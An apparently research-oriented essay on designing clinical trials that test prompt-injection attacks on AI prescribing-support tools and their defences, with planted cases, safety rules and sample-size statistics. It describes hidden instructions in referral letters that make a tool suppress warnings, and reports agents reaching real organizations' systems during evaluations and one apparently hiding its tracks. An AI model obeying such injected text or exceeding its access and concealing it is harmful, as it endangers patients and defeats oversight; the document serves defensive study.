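Replay takes few resources, and investigators can repeat it as often as they like on data from patients whose treatment is over. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, used it to find out what happens to a clinical trial when the AI that helps measure its results is bad. They took spinal X-rays from two completed trials of a drug for inflammatory arthritis of the spine. X-ray readers scored damage from 0 to 3 at 24 points on each patient's spine and added up the scores.

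The researchers tried the AI in two roles. An independent reader replaced the second radiologist, and its score counted toward the result. A supporting reader only determined whether a second radiologist had to look. They then substituted a model that gave random scores. The average total, about 10 with human readers, rose to 18.9 when the random model was an independent reader. The estimate stayed reliable when the random model was a supporting reader, because the model kept disagreeing with the first radiologist and so bringing in the second, and the only loss was the money a better model would have saved.

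That safeguard might not withstand an attack. A random score usually disagrees with the radiologist, but an attacker could make the software agree every time, so a second radiologist would never review the case. The study's conclusion that a supporting reader leaves a trial's findings intact is hard to judge from these data. Neither trial had found a significant difference between its treatment groups on this measure, so there was no significant effect that a bad model could have obscured.

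Investigators can include staff in the test by using a copy of the hospital's system. In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, Willing, Dresen and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack on patient monitors with 20 intensive care nurses in a German hospital's training facility. Each nurse looked after three patients, played by actors, with help from a colleague who secretly knew the plan. The nurses thought the study was about improving workflows. The investigators made the monitors show dangerously low blood pressure for one patient after another, although the actors said they felt well.

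No nurse rejected the readings during these three phases, which lasted only about a minute and a half each. Then all six monitors on the ward sounded an alarm and the colleague gave hints, and 12 of the 20 nurses stopped trusting the equipment. Of the other eight, four gave up and did nothing more, and four gave treatment that would have harmed a real patient. With so few participants, the 60% detection rate is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 81%. The order of events is more informative than the rate, because the nurses caught on when every monitor failed at once, whereas hidden text in a letter affects one patient.

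The investigators revealed the study's purpose afterward and reminded the nurses that they could withdraw their data. They also made psychological support available, which nobody used. A trial that makes clinicians believe they have endangered someone should offer the same.

Copies are safe only while they stay separate from care, and labels do not guarantee that. In 2014 a clinic in New York State gave two patients nonsterile saline that was meant for trainees practicing on mannequins. *Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients* (Robyn, Hunter and colleagues, 2015) reports that both were hospitalized and one developed sepsis. Staff had ordered the saline through their usual distributor and did not realize that it was not for human use. According to a conference abstract with the same title, 43 clinical facilities in 23 states had bought it.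 A fictitious prescription could get into real care in much the same way, so the copy should have no connection to a pharmacy, not even one that is switched off.

In shadow mode, investigators can run each incoming letter through two copies of the tool whose output clinicians don't see, adding the attack's hidden text to the letter for only one copy. The patient's record keeps the original letter. Investigators can then compare the two sets of warnings to see how the attack affects the tool on the clinic's current letters, and use the unaltered letters to measure how many false alarms a filter would cause there.

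Hiding the tool's output from clinicians can leave a patient at risk when the output is right. Suppose the clinic doesn't use the tool yet, and the unattacked copy warns that a real patient on methotrexate is about to get trimethoprim. The investigators know of a danger that the clinician may have missed. A pharmacist outside the research team should review severe warnings as they appear and phone the clinician when one is correct. These calls slightly change ordinary care, so the investigators should report how many there were.

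### Covert tests in working hospitals

The closest precedent for planted cases comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The images had fictitious names and numbers, and the researchers blocked them from official reporting. The radiologists had consented in writing but did not know which cases were planted, and none reported recognizing one.

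Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers planted among their routine clinic mammograms. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images contained cancer, they missed 12%. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to rarity, since only about 1% of the clinic mammograms contained cancer, even counting the planted ones. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result supports the concern that experiments with frequent attacks make detection look easier than it is in practice.

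These radiologists read mammograms in batches, hours or days after the women had gone home, so they did not expect to meet the patients. In primary care the patient is often in the room, so the investigators may need an actor. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (2020), Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 22 practices in New Jersey. Of the 64 clinicians, 59 volunteered to take part, so covert visits can be acceptable to staff who agree to them beforehand.

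Actors can also test more than the clinician. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) had actors assess medical assistants and how easy the clinic was to navigate. In an attack trial, an actor could take the prescription to a pharmacy to see whether anyone questions it. The actors need protection too. In *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study in rural China, five women trained for about two weeks, partly to learn standard phrases for refusing invasive procedures.

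Many hospitals already run covert security tests by sending staff simulated phishing emails, which imitate fraudulent messages but do no damage. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyzed a randomized study of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months. Four groups got different kinds of training whenever they clicked the link, while a control group saw only an error page.

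Training lowered the failure rate by only about 2 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, with failure rates ranging from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. If a combined trial planted one letter before installing a defense and a different letter afterward, the change of letter could easily outweigh the effect of the defense. Clinicians using different versions of the tool should therefore get the same letters over the same months.

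Using local knowledge makes a deception more effective but can also make staff angrier. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) describes an Italian hospital that randomly assigned its staff to receive either a generic email or one about online training that the hospital really required. The click rate was 7% for the generic email and 55% for the customized one. The next customized email promised a Christmas bonus that did not exist, and the unions had the campaign stopped. Planted cases should be similarly realistic in their medical details but should not involve staff members' pay, jobs or complaints.

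### One planted case from creation to removal

Suppose clinicians in a practice treat some urinary infections by reviewing a test result and prescribing a drug, without seeing the patient. The investigators want to plant the methotrexate case there. They invent a 67-year-old man instead of copying a real patient whom someone might recognize. His identification number comes from a range that the practice never gives to real people, and calls to his phone number go to the safety team, which monitors the trial and takes no part in analyzing it.

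The planted case is a patient whose record contains a urine result and a specialist's letter with a hidden instruction to suppress the AI tool's warnings. The investigators first run the case on a copy of the system to check that the instruction suppresses warnings for this patient only. If the tool carried the instruction over to the next patient, the planted case would become a real attack.

A label in the database, visible to the safety team but not to the clinicians, marks the man as fictitious. The tool must not receive the label either, because a language model might respond differently if its input included the word "fictitious". The safety team keeps its own list of planted cases on a separate computer in case the label fails.

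The connections to pharmacies, laboratories, billing and disease registries all reject the reserved numbers. A second block keeps the man's orders inside the practice. It works differently from the first because two copies of the same rule could fail for the same reason. Before releasing the case, the safety team tests these blocks by trying to send every kind of order and bill.

The safety team should also check how the practice's security software treats the letter. In the San Diego study, a wrongly configured filter quarantined nearly all the simulated emails to one control cohort in each of two months, and the researchers had to discard those data. The team also may not know about all the software connected to the records. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey for the security company Imprivata in which 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents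 were going into use without formal IT approval. An unapproved scheduling agent could find the fictitious man and give him a real patient's appointment.

The fictitious patient's case appears in a clinician's list on a day when the practice is fully staffed. If nobody opens it within four hours, the software withdraws it. If the clinician signs a prescription, the software records the drug and displays a message that the patient is fictitious and no order has left the practice. The same message appears if the clinician spends ten minutes on the case or phones the patient, because by then the test is taking time from real patients. These time limits are illustrative, and researchers should use a pilot to set the actual ones.

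If the investigators block the prescription at the practice, no pharmacist has a chance to question it. They could instead let it reach the pharmacist's screen and block it at dispensing. This would show whether the pharmacist questions it, but would leave one less barrier to trimethoprim actually being dispensed.

All staff should know before the trial that fictitious cases will appear sometime during the year, and that the results will not affect their jobs. UC San Diego Health gave its employees the same assurance. As few people as possible should know the dates, but Rizzoni and colleagues recommend involving human resources and the unions in the planning, and preparing the helpdesk for extra calls. After each fictitious case, the clinician gets a short explanation of the attack and the drug interaction.

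Within a day, the safety team deletes the man from the patient records, the search index, the practice's statistics and anything the tool has stored about him. A sealed copy goes into the trial's own archive for auditors. Staff usually cannot edit backups, so each backup should be accompanied by a list of planted numbers so that anyone who restores it knows what to delete.

The case must also stay out of any data the tool's supplier uses for training. Otherwise a trial with several hundred altered letters could accidentally poison the tool's next version. A month later, the safety team searches every connected system for the man's number again.

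### Attacks on live advice

In an intercepted live attack, the letter and the patient are real, and the investigators add the hidden text as the letter enters the tool. In the safest version, they withhold all the attacked tool's output and give the clinician advice from a second copy of the tool that was not attacked. This shows whether the live filters stop the text and how long the security team takes to notice it. It provides no evidence about how clinicians respond to an attack, because they see only the normal advice.

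A riskier version lets the clinician work with the attacked tool and relies on a later check to stop any dangerous prescription. If the check misses one dangerous prescription in 1,000, the chance that it misses at least one in 500 is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. Investigators would need about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Even with a perfect check, the clinician could already have given the patient bad advice based on the attacked tool's output. Planted cases provide nearly the same information about clinicians without involving a patient, so the riskier version seems hard to justify in a first trial.

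### Staff who expect a test

Staff who know that fictitious cases are coming may check letters more carefully than usual, and the trial would then understate the danger of a real attack. Some evidence from phishing supports this concern. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covered more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six institutions and found that repeated campaigns were associated with lower odds of clicking. The study was not randomized, so better filters or emails that were easier to recognize as phishing could explain part of this. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which trained employees did no better than those who were only warned about the consequences of failing future tests, so the warning may account for most of the benefit of training.

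But people who expect tests can still fall for them. The San Diego employees knew about the simulations, and 56% of them still clicked at least once in eight months. At the Italian hospital, the click rate for customized emails fell from 55% to 21% between the first two campaigns, but this may not mean that staff became more cautious, because an upgraded filter had sent 1,600 of the 2,700 emails in the second campaign to junk folders. If all the clicks came from the 1,100 emails that reached an inbox, the rate there was 51%, only slightly lower than in the first campaign.

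Tests can also change what staff count as suspicious. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) inserted test images into a simulated screening task. The images shifted participants' threshold for reporting a tumor, but there was no convincing evidence that participants became better at telling tumors from normal tissue. Clinicians who expect planted letters might similarly report more attacks only because they report more letters of every kind. The trial should therefore track false reports about ordinary letters throughout.

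Staff may also learn what the tests look like. Many airports project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of passengers' bags to keep security officers alert and to measure how many weapons they find. Officers at one European airport found 88% of the fictitious weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers there to rate 600 of these images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a weapon where no terrorist would hide it. If officers recognize some tests by their flaws, the 88% overstates how well they would find real weapons.

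Most of the flaws in the images came from the background. Officers found a problem in 65% of the images showing loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those showing a bag. Investigators should look for similar background flaws in planted records, such as a 67-year-old with no earlier visits.

Three measures reduce the effect of expectation, though none removes it. The first is to test rarely. If a clinician sees 20 patients a day and gets one planted case every three months, about one in 1,200 cases would be planted. This makes the trial slow, since ten clinicians would produce only 40 observations a year.

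Investigators can also use a long run-in period. They announce the trial but plant no attacks for several months, while computer logs record how often clinicians open the original letter before prescribing. If that rate rises after the announcement and then returns to its old level, the novelty has probably worn off and the tests can begin.

The investigators can also compare the tested clinics with clinics that receive no planted cases. If clinicians open the original letter for 12% of prescriptions in the tested clinics and 8% in the others, testing has probably changed their habits, provided the two groups were alike before the trial. A third group that hears the announcement but receives no cases would separate the effect of expecting tests from the effect of experiencing them. The investigators cannot observe how staff in untested clinics respond to an attack unless one takes place there.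 If they have approval from the outset, they could plant a single case in each untested clinic at the end of the trial.

Clinicians' watchfulness distorts a comparison between the original and defended versions less, because clinicians using either version expect tests. It could still make the defense look less useful than it is if alert clinicians catch attacks that the defense would have stopped.

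### Safeguards and stopping rules

Testers should have their own accounts, which give access only to the trial's systems and expire after each session. They should work on a network with no connection to the hospital's live systems. Planted cases must still enter the live systems, so one trained member of the safety team loads each finished case.

Someone independent of both the investigators and the tool's supplier should be on call whenever a test is running. This person needs the authority to stop the test without asking anyone, and a single control that withdraws every planted case and cuts off the testers' access. The safety team should try out that control regularly.

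Stopping a test may mean switching off the tool, so every practice needs a fallback. Hospitals have often had to improvise one. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians remembered chaotic nights of prescribing on paper without leadership or a defined protocol, and suggested action cards like those used in other major incidents. Abbou and colleagues mention an Irish orthopedic service that arranged transfers between hospitals after an attack using printed scans, secure messages and sometimes WhatsApp, which Israeli law would have prohibited.

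Rehearsal can reveal such problems in advance. In *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation*, Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues (2024) had one physician treat four simulated intensive care patients without electronic records, laboratory results, scans or the usual communication systems. The physician managed all four, but had previously worked through a real ransomware attack, so the pilot shows only that such a rehearsal is feasible. Before the trial, each practice could spend half a day working without the prescribing tool, using a drug-interaction reference that does not depend on it.

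The protocol should state in advance what will stop the trial.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A planted order or bill reaches anyone outside the trial | Stop tests at every practice until the safety team has found and fixed the cause |
| A clinician receives altered advice about a real patient | Stop, phone the clinician at once and check the patient's treatment |
| The safety team loses its view of the planted cases | Withdraw them all automatically |
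| A practice is short of staff or has an emergency | Pause tests at that practice |
| The attack works so well that ordinary use of the tool looks unsafe | Tell the supplier and the practices, and suspend the tool if there is no quick remedy |

A single event in either of the top two rows is enough to stop the trial, since the expected number is zero. Harmful decisions about fictitious patients are not a reason to stop, because they are what the trial measures. The last row is needed because real patients depend on the same tool, and investigators who find a serious weakness in it should not wait a year to publish.

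A real attack could also occur during the trial, and staff might dismiss it as one of the tests. The safety team must be able to tell within minutes whether a suspicious letter is on its list of planted letters. If it isn't, or if nobody can say, the practice should treat the letter as a real attack. All planted cases should then be removed from the system so that the security team doesn't waste time on them. The investigators should preserve the computer logs and report results from the affected period separately.

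### When the attacker is an AI agent

Investigators may want to use an AI agent, a model that can plan and carry out actions with other software, to search for letters that defeat the tool. An agent can try thousands of variations overnight. It may also use methods that the threat model excludes, such as guessing an administrator's password to make a warning disappear. In July 2026, AI developers disclosed that misconfigured security evaluations had allowed their models to reach the systems of real organizations. The barriers around a test therefore have to hold even if the agent ignores instructions to stay inside it.

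The agent should attack only a copy of the tool that contains fictitious records, on a network that blocks all outside connections. Many agents depend on a model that runs on a supplier's servers. For these, a relay can pass text to and from the model and nothing else, and the supplier must switch off any web access on its side. Before the first run, human testers should try to reach the Internet and the hospital from inside the test network.

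Bettelheim quotes an Imprivata executive who recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. The advice is sound, though the executive's company sells security. Bettelheim also repeats a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide its tracks. The trial's logs should therefore go to a computer that the agent cannot reach. Any attempt to contact a forbidden address should end the run automatically. The independent person should also be able to end it without the agent's cooperation, by cutting the connection and canceling the credentials.

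Only the finished letters should leave the test network. A person should inspect the full text of each one, including any invisible characters, because a letter that suppresses a warning might also contain an instruction to send patient records elsewhere. The investigators then process each letter with a fresh copy of the tool and record everything it tries to do.

The tool under test may be an agent. Experts told Bettelheim that an outsider could use injected prompts to take over an agent working under a physician's supervision, and make it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. Before planting a letter containing such a prompt in a live practice, investigators should remove the tool's ability to send messages, change orders or open other patients' records. If the tool cannot work without those abilities, they should run the attack only on a copy of the system.

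## Sample size and analysis, with a worked design

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is a useful guide to how many patients a combined trial would need, because it measured patient outcomes in ordinary primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. For 52 of the officers in the trial, the language model GPT-4o checked their notes during each consultation and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. The other 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off.

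The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Its primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference was not statistically significant.

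### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. These odds were 102/4,591 in the AI group and 94/4,560 in the control group. The crude odds ratio is therefore 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the tool, but the adjusted ratio is 0.77, meaning lower odds.

The adjusted analysis took account of each patient's clinic and clinical officer, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. As an example with invented failure rates, suppose treatment failed in 4% of Zimmerman patients with the tool and 5% without it, and in 0.8% and 1% of Pipeline patients. The tool would do better at both clinics, but across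 the two combined, treatment would fail in 3.8% of the AI group and only 2.6% of the control group, because most of the AI patients came from the clinic with more failures.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but 23% is the adjusted reduction in the odds of failure. The AI group had eight more failures than the control group.

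The adjusted ratio is the better estimate of the tool's effect, because a patient's clinic can affect the outcome and the tool cannot change which clinic the patient attends. It is still imprecise, since the interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The estimates for individual clinics favored the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than 16 independent results would give, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

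The method of adjustment can also change the result. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* distinguishes the average effect per patient from the average effect per cluster. The two differ if, for example, the tool helps less when a clinician has many patients to see. Mixed-effects models, the type used in the Kenyan trial, can then give biased estimates of both. In one trial analyzed in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, the odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on which effect the researchers estimated, and only some of the estimates were statistically significant.

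A combined trial that aims to count harmed patients should estimate the effect per patient and name its method in the protocol. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* that a simple average of the clinicians' results estimates the effect per cluster and may be biased for the effect per patient. Investigators can also prevent much of the imbalance by randomizing clinicians separately within each clinic.

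### Process outcomes, safety and security in the Kenyan trial

The tool improved the clinical notes. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 encounters, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group. The odds ratios were 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for a comprehensive note. Some of this improvement may reflect better writing more than better care, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. Neither correct antibiotic use nor patient satisfaction differed significantly between the groups.

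The panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and judged 42 of them (4.2%) somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. This review could not have detected the referral-letter attack, because an encounter in which the attacker had turned a red signal green would not have been in the sample.

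There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The odds ratio for death or hospitalization was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the result does not rule out a near doubling of the odds. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the lack of a difference does not establish equal safety.

The trial had no security endpoint and included no attack, although the report describes protections such as individual logins and the removal of patients' names before the model processed their data. The closest event to an attack was a configuration error that accidentally gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, causing 45 protocol violations before staff corrected it. An earlier paper on the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), reports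 that staff at Penda Health, which runs the clinics, red-teamed the tool before use by deliberately trying to make it fail. Their stated aim was safety and usability for clinicians.

### Sample size for a clinical difference

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power and a two-sided significance level of 5%, the approximate number of patients needed in each arm is:

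*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the outcome rates in the two arms. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

Suppose investigators want to know whether a defense raises treatment failure from 2.0% to 2.5% in ordinary care. They need about 13,800 patients per arm if all the patients are independent. A cluster-randomized trial has to multiply this number by the design effect:

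*Design effect* = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

*m* is the number of patients per clinician. *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than other patients and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.89. The trial then needs about 26,100 patients and 290 clinicians in each arm, or 580 clinicians altogether, compared with 103 in the Kenyan trial.

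Each additional patient from the same clinician adds less information. With a correlation of 0.01, 90 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 48 independent patients, and 180 provide as much as 65. No clinician can provide more information than 100 independent patients, however many they treat, so each arm needs at least 139 clinicians. The trial also needs more patients if some clinicians see many more than others. If the standard deviation of the number of patients per clinician is half the average, the trial needs about 29,200 patients per arm.

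Investigators often assume a value for the correlation. A protocol for a trial of software to prevent falls, *Effects of a clinical decision support system and patient portal*, also assumed 0.01, with 77 patients per cluster. It aimed to detect a reduction in injuries from 22% to 12% and called for 385 patients per arm, close to the 383 that the two formulas give. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. Small differences in the correlation matter when clusters are large, so investigators should estimate it from their own clinics' records.

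The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and had little chance of detecting a smaller benefit. Michigan Public quotes co-author Bilal Mateen as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people. It presents this as the number for treatment failure, but the figure fits rarer outcomes better. Detecting a 23% reduction in the odds of treatment failure from a 2% baseline would take about 50,000 patients in total, after adjusting for clustering with the design effect of 1.89. For deaths and hospitalizations, which affected 0.37% of the control group, detecting the same relative reduction would take about 144,000 patients even before that adjustment. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) also links its figure of more than 100,000 patients to outcomes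 such as hospitalization and death.

### Adding an attack

The next calculation uses four invented inputs for the referral-letter attack. The third input combines two links of the causal chain, because the clinician must both miss the change and act on it.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Encounters that contain an attack | 1 in 200 |
| Attacks that succeed in changing the output | 30% |
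| Successful attacks that the clinician acts on | 50% |
| Patients harmed when the clinician acts | 20% |

The expected harm is 0.005 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.00015, or 15 harmed patients per 100,000 encounters. If 2.0% of patients would have a bad outcome without the attacks, the attacks raise the rate to 2.015%. Detecting that rise directly would take about 13.7 million patients per arm before adjusting for clustering. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day. At that rate, recruiting both arms would take about 75 years.

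The required sample size is so large mainly because attacks are rare. If every encounter in one arm contained an attack, the rate of bad outcomes there would be 5%, and fewer than 600 patients per arm would be enough. But investigators would be attacking the advice about every patient in that arm, which no ethics committee should allow.

The earlier review of accidental errors in the Kenyan clinics gives a rough check on two of the inputs. Clinicians there acted on 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), close to the 50% assumed here. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up found no patient harmed by any of the 67. If the 67 were independent and the follow-up missed nothing, the true rate of harm was probably below 4.4%, far less than the assumed 20%.

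An attacker would choose more dangerous errors than software makes by accident, so the 4.4% is not an upper limit for attacks. It is a good reason to vary the 20% when using the example.

### Estimating each link separately

Investigators can avoid a trial that would be impossible to run by measuring each step from attack to patient harm separately, in a setting where that step happens often enough to study. They can attack a copy of the tool to estimate how often an attack changes its advice, and use experiments with simulated patients to estimate how often clinicians follow the altered advice. To estimate how often the resulting prescription harms patients, they can study the records of patients who received the same dangerous prescription by accident. The sample sizes below are illustrative.

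| Link | Sample | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack changes the output | 300 independent attempts on a copy of the tool | 30% | 25% to 35% |
| The clinician acts on it | 37 physicians with 10 attacked cases each | 50% | 43% to 57% |
| The patient comes to harm | Records of 100 patients who received the same prescription | 20% | 13% to 29% |

The third estimate is the least reliable because patients who received the prescription by accident may have been sicker, or more closely monitored, than those an attacker would choose.

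**Sizing the clinician experiment**

The figure of 37 physicians comes from a separate calculation for an experiment that compares the original tool with a defended version when both are under attack. Suppose physicians using the original tool make harmful choices in 49% of decisions, as in the neurocritical care experiment, and investigators hope the defense will lower this to 35%. The first formula gives 191 independent decisions per arm. If each physician makes 10 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Each arm then needs 363 decisions, which requires 37 physicians.

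The neurocritical care results suggest that a correlation of 0.1 may be too low, because 35 of the 225 physicians made no harmful decision with the adversarial model, far more than expected by chance. In a simple model where each physician has a personal error rate, it would take a correlation of roughly 0.3 to produce that many, and the experiment would then need 71 physicians per arm. A pilot study could show which figure is closer to the true correlation.

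If all the physicians work through the same ten cases, the experiment may show convincingly that the defense works for those ten without showing whether it works for others. Investigators could instead write 40 cases, give each physician a random ten, and account for the differences between cases in the analysis.

Comparing two decisions about the same patient can reduce the number of participants further. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The same health worker wrote both plans for the same patient, so differences between patients or health workers cannot explain a difference in quality. However, the design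 measures the plans, not their effects on health, and drafting a plan first may make health workers more resistant to bad advice.

### When no attack succeeds

Even if a defense stops every attack in a test, the true success rate of attacks can still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of no successes in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so investigators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

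The bound depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 letters and ran each one ten times. If a letter that fails once always fails, the test contains 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Investigators should therefore report how many different letters they used and how many times they ran each one.

The 1% bound applies only to more letters of the same kind, so it does not hold against an adaptive attacker, who can switch to a different kind. For instance, a filter might stop all 300 letters with hidden text in English but miss the same instruction in another language. The estimated success rate would be below 1%, but a letter in that other language would almost certainly work.

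Testing 3,000 letters of the same kind would lower the bound to 0.1% but would not reduce this danger. Investigators would learn more by giving skilled testers the extra time to look for a new kind of attack. They should report the 1% as applying only to the tested letters.

### Threshold analysis when nobody knows the attack frequency

Suppose a defense halves the attack success rate from 30% to 15%. It also blocks useful advice in 2% of all encounters, and 0.5% of the patients affected come to harm as a result. With one encounter in 200 under attack, the harms per 100,000 encounters are:

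| | Original tool | Defended version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from attacks | 15 | 7.5 |
| Harm from blocked advice | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 17.5 |

The defense prevents 7.5 harms and causes 10, so it makes patients slightly worse off even though it stops half of the successful attacks. In a test of the model alone, it would have looked like a clear improvement.

This conclusion depends on an invented attack frequency, and a combined trial cannot measure the real one. Investigators can instead use threshold analysis, in which they calculate the break-even frequency, where the defense prevents as much harm as it causes, and then ask whether the real frequency is likely to be higher or lower.

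In the example, the defense prevents 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.015 harms per attacked encounter and causes 0.005 harms per encounter in which it blocks advice. Preventing the harm from one attack therefore offsets the harm from three blocked encounters. The defense blocks advice in one encounter in 50, so it prevents as much harm as it causes when one encounter in 150 is under attack. The earlier formula, *c*/(*c* + *g*), gives one in 151 because it includes the harm from blocked advice only in encounters without an attack.

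At Penda's clinics, one in 150 would mean nearly seven attacked visits a day. If the managers thought that implausible, they could reject this defense without knowing the true frequency of attacks. If they expected one attacked visit a year, they could accept only a defense that blocked useful advice at most about three times a year.

The threshold also shows which improvements to the defense matter most. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

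| Change to the example | The defense breaks even when attacks affect |
|---|---|
| None | 1 encounter in 150 |
| It blocks useful advice in 0.2% of encounters, not 2% | 1 in 1,500 |
| It stops 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, not 50% | 1 in 270 |
| Clinicians act on 25% of successful attacks, not 50% | 1 in 75 |
| Acting on a successful attack harms 4.4% of patients, not 20% | 1 in 33 |

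Making the defense interfere less often helps much more than making it stop almost every attack. Even a defense that stopped every attack would break even only at one in 300.

Threshold analysis assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate, but attackers may send nothing for a year and then target every patient in a clinic for a week. A defense that causes net harm over the year could be valuable during that week, so a clinic might keep it ready and switch it on after a warning. The attack rate can also depend on whether a clinic uses the defense, because attackers may prefer clinics without one.

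**Measuring the cost of blocked advice**

The harm from blocked advice is also hard to measure directly. To estimate the 0.5% to within a quarter of a percentage point either way, investigators would have to follow about 3,100 patients whose clinicians missed useful advice. If clinicians miss useful advice in 2% of encounters, finding that many patients would take about 153,000 encounters.

A more practical method is to run the defended version in shadow mode beside the original, collect every warning that only the original gives, and have experts rate how dangerous it would have been to miss each one. These ratings yield a rate of potential harm. Investigators should measure harm from attacks on the same scale, because comparing potential harm from the defense with actual injuries from attacks would make the defense look worse than it is.

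### Uncertainty across the chain

Multiplying the three link estimates gives a 3% chance that an attempted attack harms the patient. This figure is more uncertain than the estimate for any single link. Multiplying the three lower limits, and then the three upper limits, gives a range of about 1.4% to 5.8%. That range is too wide, because the three estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high.

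A better method adds the relative variances. For a link with probability *p* and *n* independent observations, the relative variance is approximately (1 − *p*)/(*np*). The values are 0.008 for the attack's success, 0.005 for the clinician's action and 0.040 for harm to the patient, which add up to 0.053. The square root of this sum is 0.23, and e^(1.96 × 0.23) is about 1.57. Dividing and multiplying 3% by 1.57 gives a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 4.7%.

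The harm link accounts for about three quarters of the variance. Doubling its sample from 100 patients to 200 would narrow the interval to 2.1–4.3%, while doubling the number of attack attempts would hardly change it. Investigators can do this calculation before the study begins and spend their money on the link that contributes the most variance.

With attacks on one encounter in 200, the interval corresponds to 10 to 24 harms per 100,000 encounters. The same uncertainty moves the defense's break-even attack frequency between roughly one in 96 encounters and one in 235, if its cost and its effect on attack success are known exactly. The attack frequency affects expected harm far more, from 150 per 100,000 encounters at one attack in 20 to 0.15 at one in 20,000. A single figure for expected harm would hide this variation, so investigators should report the harm per attempted attack and let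 each clinic apply its own range of frequencies.

The interval also covers only sampling error. It does not account for the possibility that clinicians behave differently with real patients, that an attacker finds a more effective letter, or that links are dependent because the same patients are at higher risk at several steps. Investigators should repeat the calculation with less favorable assumptions and report all the results.

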